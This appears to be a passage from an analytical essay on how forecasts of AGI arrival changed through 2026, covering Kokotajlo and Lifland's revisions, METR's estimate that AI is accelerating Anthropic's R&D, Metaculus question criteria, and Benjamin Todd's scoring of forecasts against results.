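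If the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeats this question, a higher vote for "rapid" could mean that panelists expect more from AI, that they think their colleagues now need less progress to call it rapid, or that more of them understand the question. For now, FRI mostly asks panelists to forecast what would happen under each scenario. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Panelists don't have to guess how others will vote on these questions, but those who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes still have to forecast for a world with more progress than they expect.

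## Forecasters who publish each change of view, to November 2026

A few forecasters publish dated estimates and explain each change, whereas readers of a survey usually have to guess why its date moved. Because the same person makes every estimate, a revision can't result from asking different people. The stated reason can also show whether the forecaster was reacting to what AI systems had done or had rethought the forecast. But there are only a handful of these forecasters, most of them already expected AI to matter a great deal, and they influence one another.

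Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have one of the longest records of published forecasts. In April 2025 they helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

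| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably GPT-4 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: an early forecasting model and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about what benchmarks leave out. Lifland: results from two forecasting models |
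| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to a model, and signs that AI tools slowed some programmers |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |

Lifland was much more surprised than Kokotajlo by AI progress over the same four and a half years. Lifland's date moved about 25 years earlier, so he foresaw 15% of the progress if the cause was a one-off gain and 35% if he had misjudged the pace. Kokotajlo's date moved more than a year later, so his share is above 100% by either formula (own arithmetic). He had made his big revision in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, when he moved his date from about 2050 to 2030. The surveys of AI researchers show no comparable change until 2023.

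The dates in the table are not all for the same event. The date Kokotajlo gave in 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one he gave in 2023 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why he moved his forecast to 2038, and that he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

### When the dates moved later

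Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date later by about two and a half years, and Lifland moved his by about three and a half (own arithmetic). Yet in 2025, scores on the four percentage-scored tests in AI Digest's survey rose somewhat more than the median respondent expected, whereas we would expect them to have fallen short if AI had simply disappointed the two forecasters.

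The stated reasons help to explain this. Lifland mostly cites corrections to one model and early results from another. These changed his view of how far away AGI was, but they didn't show that AI systems had improved less than he expected. The evidence about programmers does concern AI's abilities, but it is about how useful AI is at work, which test scores may miss. Kokotajlo's remark that events were running behind *AI 2027* is closer to saying that progress had disappointed him, though the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, and his median was already a year later than the scenario when they published it.

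### New evidence and a lower bar

In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, for two reasons. Time horizons had been doubling faster, roughly every four months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an "automated coder" from three years to one year. He defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

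An example shows how much each change could matter. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes about nine doublings, or 63 months if each takes seven months. If each doubling takes four months, the total falls to 36 months, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts it to 30. Faster progress accounts for 27 of the 33 months saved, and the lower requirement for six. If we lower the requirement first, it accounts for 11 months, because each doubling it removes would have taken seven months instead of four (own arithmetic).

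Only the faster doubling counts as surprise about progress. Lowering the bar would move the forecast date earlier even in a year when AI systems did not improve.

Some of the evidence about doubling times also came from measuring past progress better. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for the period since 2019. The new estimate surprised anyone who had relied on the older figure, but part of the progress it measured had happened a year or more earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the faster trend. It fits several curves to four measures of capability and tests which best predict data left out of the fit. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

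A forecaster can lower the bar in response to evidence that AI is useful at a lower level of ability than he had assumed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes an error of this kind. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. METR's measure would not show this surprise about what AI can do. To classify Kokotajlo's change in the same way, we would need to know what persuaded him that one year was enough.

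### The August update

By August, the AI Futures Project had stopped relying only on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Its forecasters added one method based on revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate.

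Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. If uplift were 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would lead to spring 2030 (own arithmetic).

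The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is modest support at best, since he guessed the inputs to all of them. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that fit their existing views.

Their dates moved only slightly earlier in August, and some of that movement may have come from a change in what they were forecasting. They decided to start forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who had previously allowed for regulation or a deliberate pause would now give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI.

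They also estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures they included. After an earlier grading put the pace at 65%, a critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of its predicted level, and that the average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centers. Someone noted in reply that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the level in the scenario.

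### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The biggest change followed an investigation at Anthropic, where METR staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the company were actually improving them 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

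The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A forecaster who expected the earlier rate to continue would therefore have foreseen about 53% of the past year's gain (36% to 67% across the interval; own arithmetic).

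Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it had data on newer models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, adds that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. At 1.4, the same forecaster would have foreseen 71% of the gain. The difference between the figures for Anthropic and for all developers matters here because a company can speed up by catching up with its rivals while the field advances more steadily.

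METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

METR also lists reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look too fast by comparison. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the practical effect of new models.

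Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the removed details would have helped other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much.

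Few people seem to have expected a speedup this large. METR's researchers write that they would have found it surprising beforehand, because returns to research tend to diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power. They had at least considered the possibility by May, when METR (2026) criticized a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work. In the spring, the writer Benjamin Todd said in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he didn't think AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He thought the company might have caught up after lagging, or trained an unusually large model.

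### The November update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this much AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". They calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly what crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, own arithmetic). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

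Their new dates are much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

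Much of the revision seems to come from progress that has already happened. In one of their simplest calculations, they assume that the recent pace continues without speeding up further, and still get July or September 2027. Their full model, which lets AI accelerate its own development, gives February 2027. The gap between the two results doesn't reflect only expected future acceleration, because in the full model they usually also assume that today's systems are better at choosing research directions.

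To get the February date, the forecasters kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. This is a reasonable use of new evidence if the model is sound. But the model had just given that outcome a very low probability, and the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters list possible flaws in the model but reach no firm conclusion about which caused the error. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates were later.

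The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR gives a wide range, so someone who had good reasons in August to think such a speedup very unlikely should probably settle on a figure somewhat below METR's central estimate. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions. They say METR's report was the largest single influence on their new dates. Much of the evidence behind that report is secret, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

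In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the report should not have been a surprise. He made only minor changes to his views and points out that Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. He is right that anyone who first reacted in November was late, but this criticism applies less to the AI Futures Project, whose previous forecast dates from August, before Anthropic published the figure.

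He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the true figure is 1.7, Greenblatt foresaw roughly 70% of the current pace of progress, but only about 20% to 40% of the increase in that pace (own arithmetic). A forecaster can be mostly right about how much AI systems will improve in a year and still be badly wrong about acceleration. The error in acceleration has a much larger effect on forecasts of distant dates.

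Better public evidence may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 20, 2026) assessed publicly available models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Why the Metaculus date moved the other way

The Metaculus community's forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, ending at August 23, 2028. If this shift measured surprise, it would mean that AI had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected in a year when most other evidence suggested the opposite.

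Another possible explanation is the question's detailed criteria. A single system has to pass a conversation test, score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. The date depends on whichever requirement someone demonstrates last. AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on an old video game under those rules, so general ability could rise a great deal without bringing the date closer.

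*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay written for a contest on Metaculus, describes earlier problems with similar criteria. For a separate question about *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best system came close to exploring all the rooms but needed 24 times as much play as the rules allowed. Two questions about Winograd schemas depended on annual competitions that the organizers later canceled, although AI systems were improving quickly on similar puzzles elsewhere. The essay uses earlier predicted dates as a rough sign of surprise, but warns that this may be "fundamentally incorrect".

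A forecast date can move later just because nobody has run the test yet. Suppose forecasters believe that AI is already good enough to pass, or soon will be, and that there is a 28% chance each year that someone will demonstrate it under the rules. The median date is then always about 2.1 years away. In July 2026 this gives August 2028, which matches the actual forecast, and a year earlier it would have given late summer 2027 (own arithmetic). The forecast could therefore have moved up to a year later without any bad news about AI.

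Forecasters may also have become more pessimistic for a time, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in 2025. To tell these explanations apart, Metaculus would have to ask separately when a system will be able to meet the criteria and when someone will prove that it can.

### Benjamin Todd's scores

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. It covers forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and Todd himself, who made some of his as a member of FRI's LEAP panel. For each question, he noted who had been closest and whether his own range had contained the result. He did not calculate a single accuracy score.

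By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Five of his results are below.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
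| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is higher than the 33% that FRI reported for GPT-5.2. If both results cover the same 15 problems, AI solved eight of them instead of five, so the experts foresaw about 16% of the gain and Todd foresaw 35% (own arithmetic).

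Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, which made him underestimate gains on tests with low starting scores. The same amount of progress that takes a system from 2% to 4% may well take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

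The most extreme miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by Grace's team, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. Todd, who had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, notes that formal validation could take years. If the solution holds up, AI did in less than two years what the typical researcher had expected to take about 30. Under the linear model, that researcher foresaw about 6% of the progress (own arithmetic). But this is one milestone out of many, and it stands out because it came so early.

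His choice of questions affects his overall verdict, partly because four of the five in the table have a deadline at the end of 2026 and he scored them in October. A forecast that AI has already beaten is certain to be too low, but nobody can yet call a forecast too high, because AI still has time to reach it. Suppose ten forecasts are due in December, and five will prove too low and five too high. If AI has passed three of them by October, the count at that point is three too low and none too high. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are much too large for early scoring to explain, but it does make the number of underestimates a poor guide to how common they are.

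Most of the questions also concern test scores or revenue, which have risen quickly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A list with more questions about the wider economy would have made forecasters look less surprised.

The favorable score for company leaders depends on how Todd measures their errors. He says a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. An event that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but it took three times as long as predicted. He also applies this rule to public statements that often lack a precise definition or a probability, while the panelists had to give a number.
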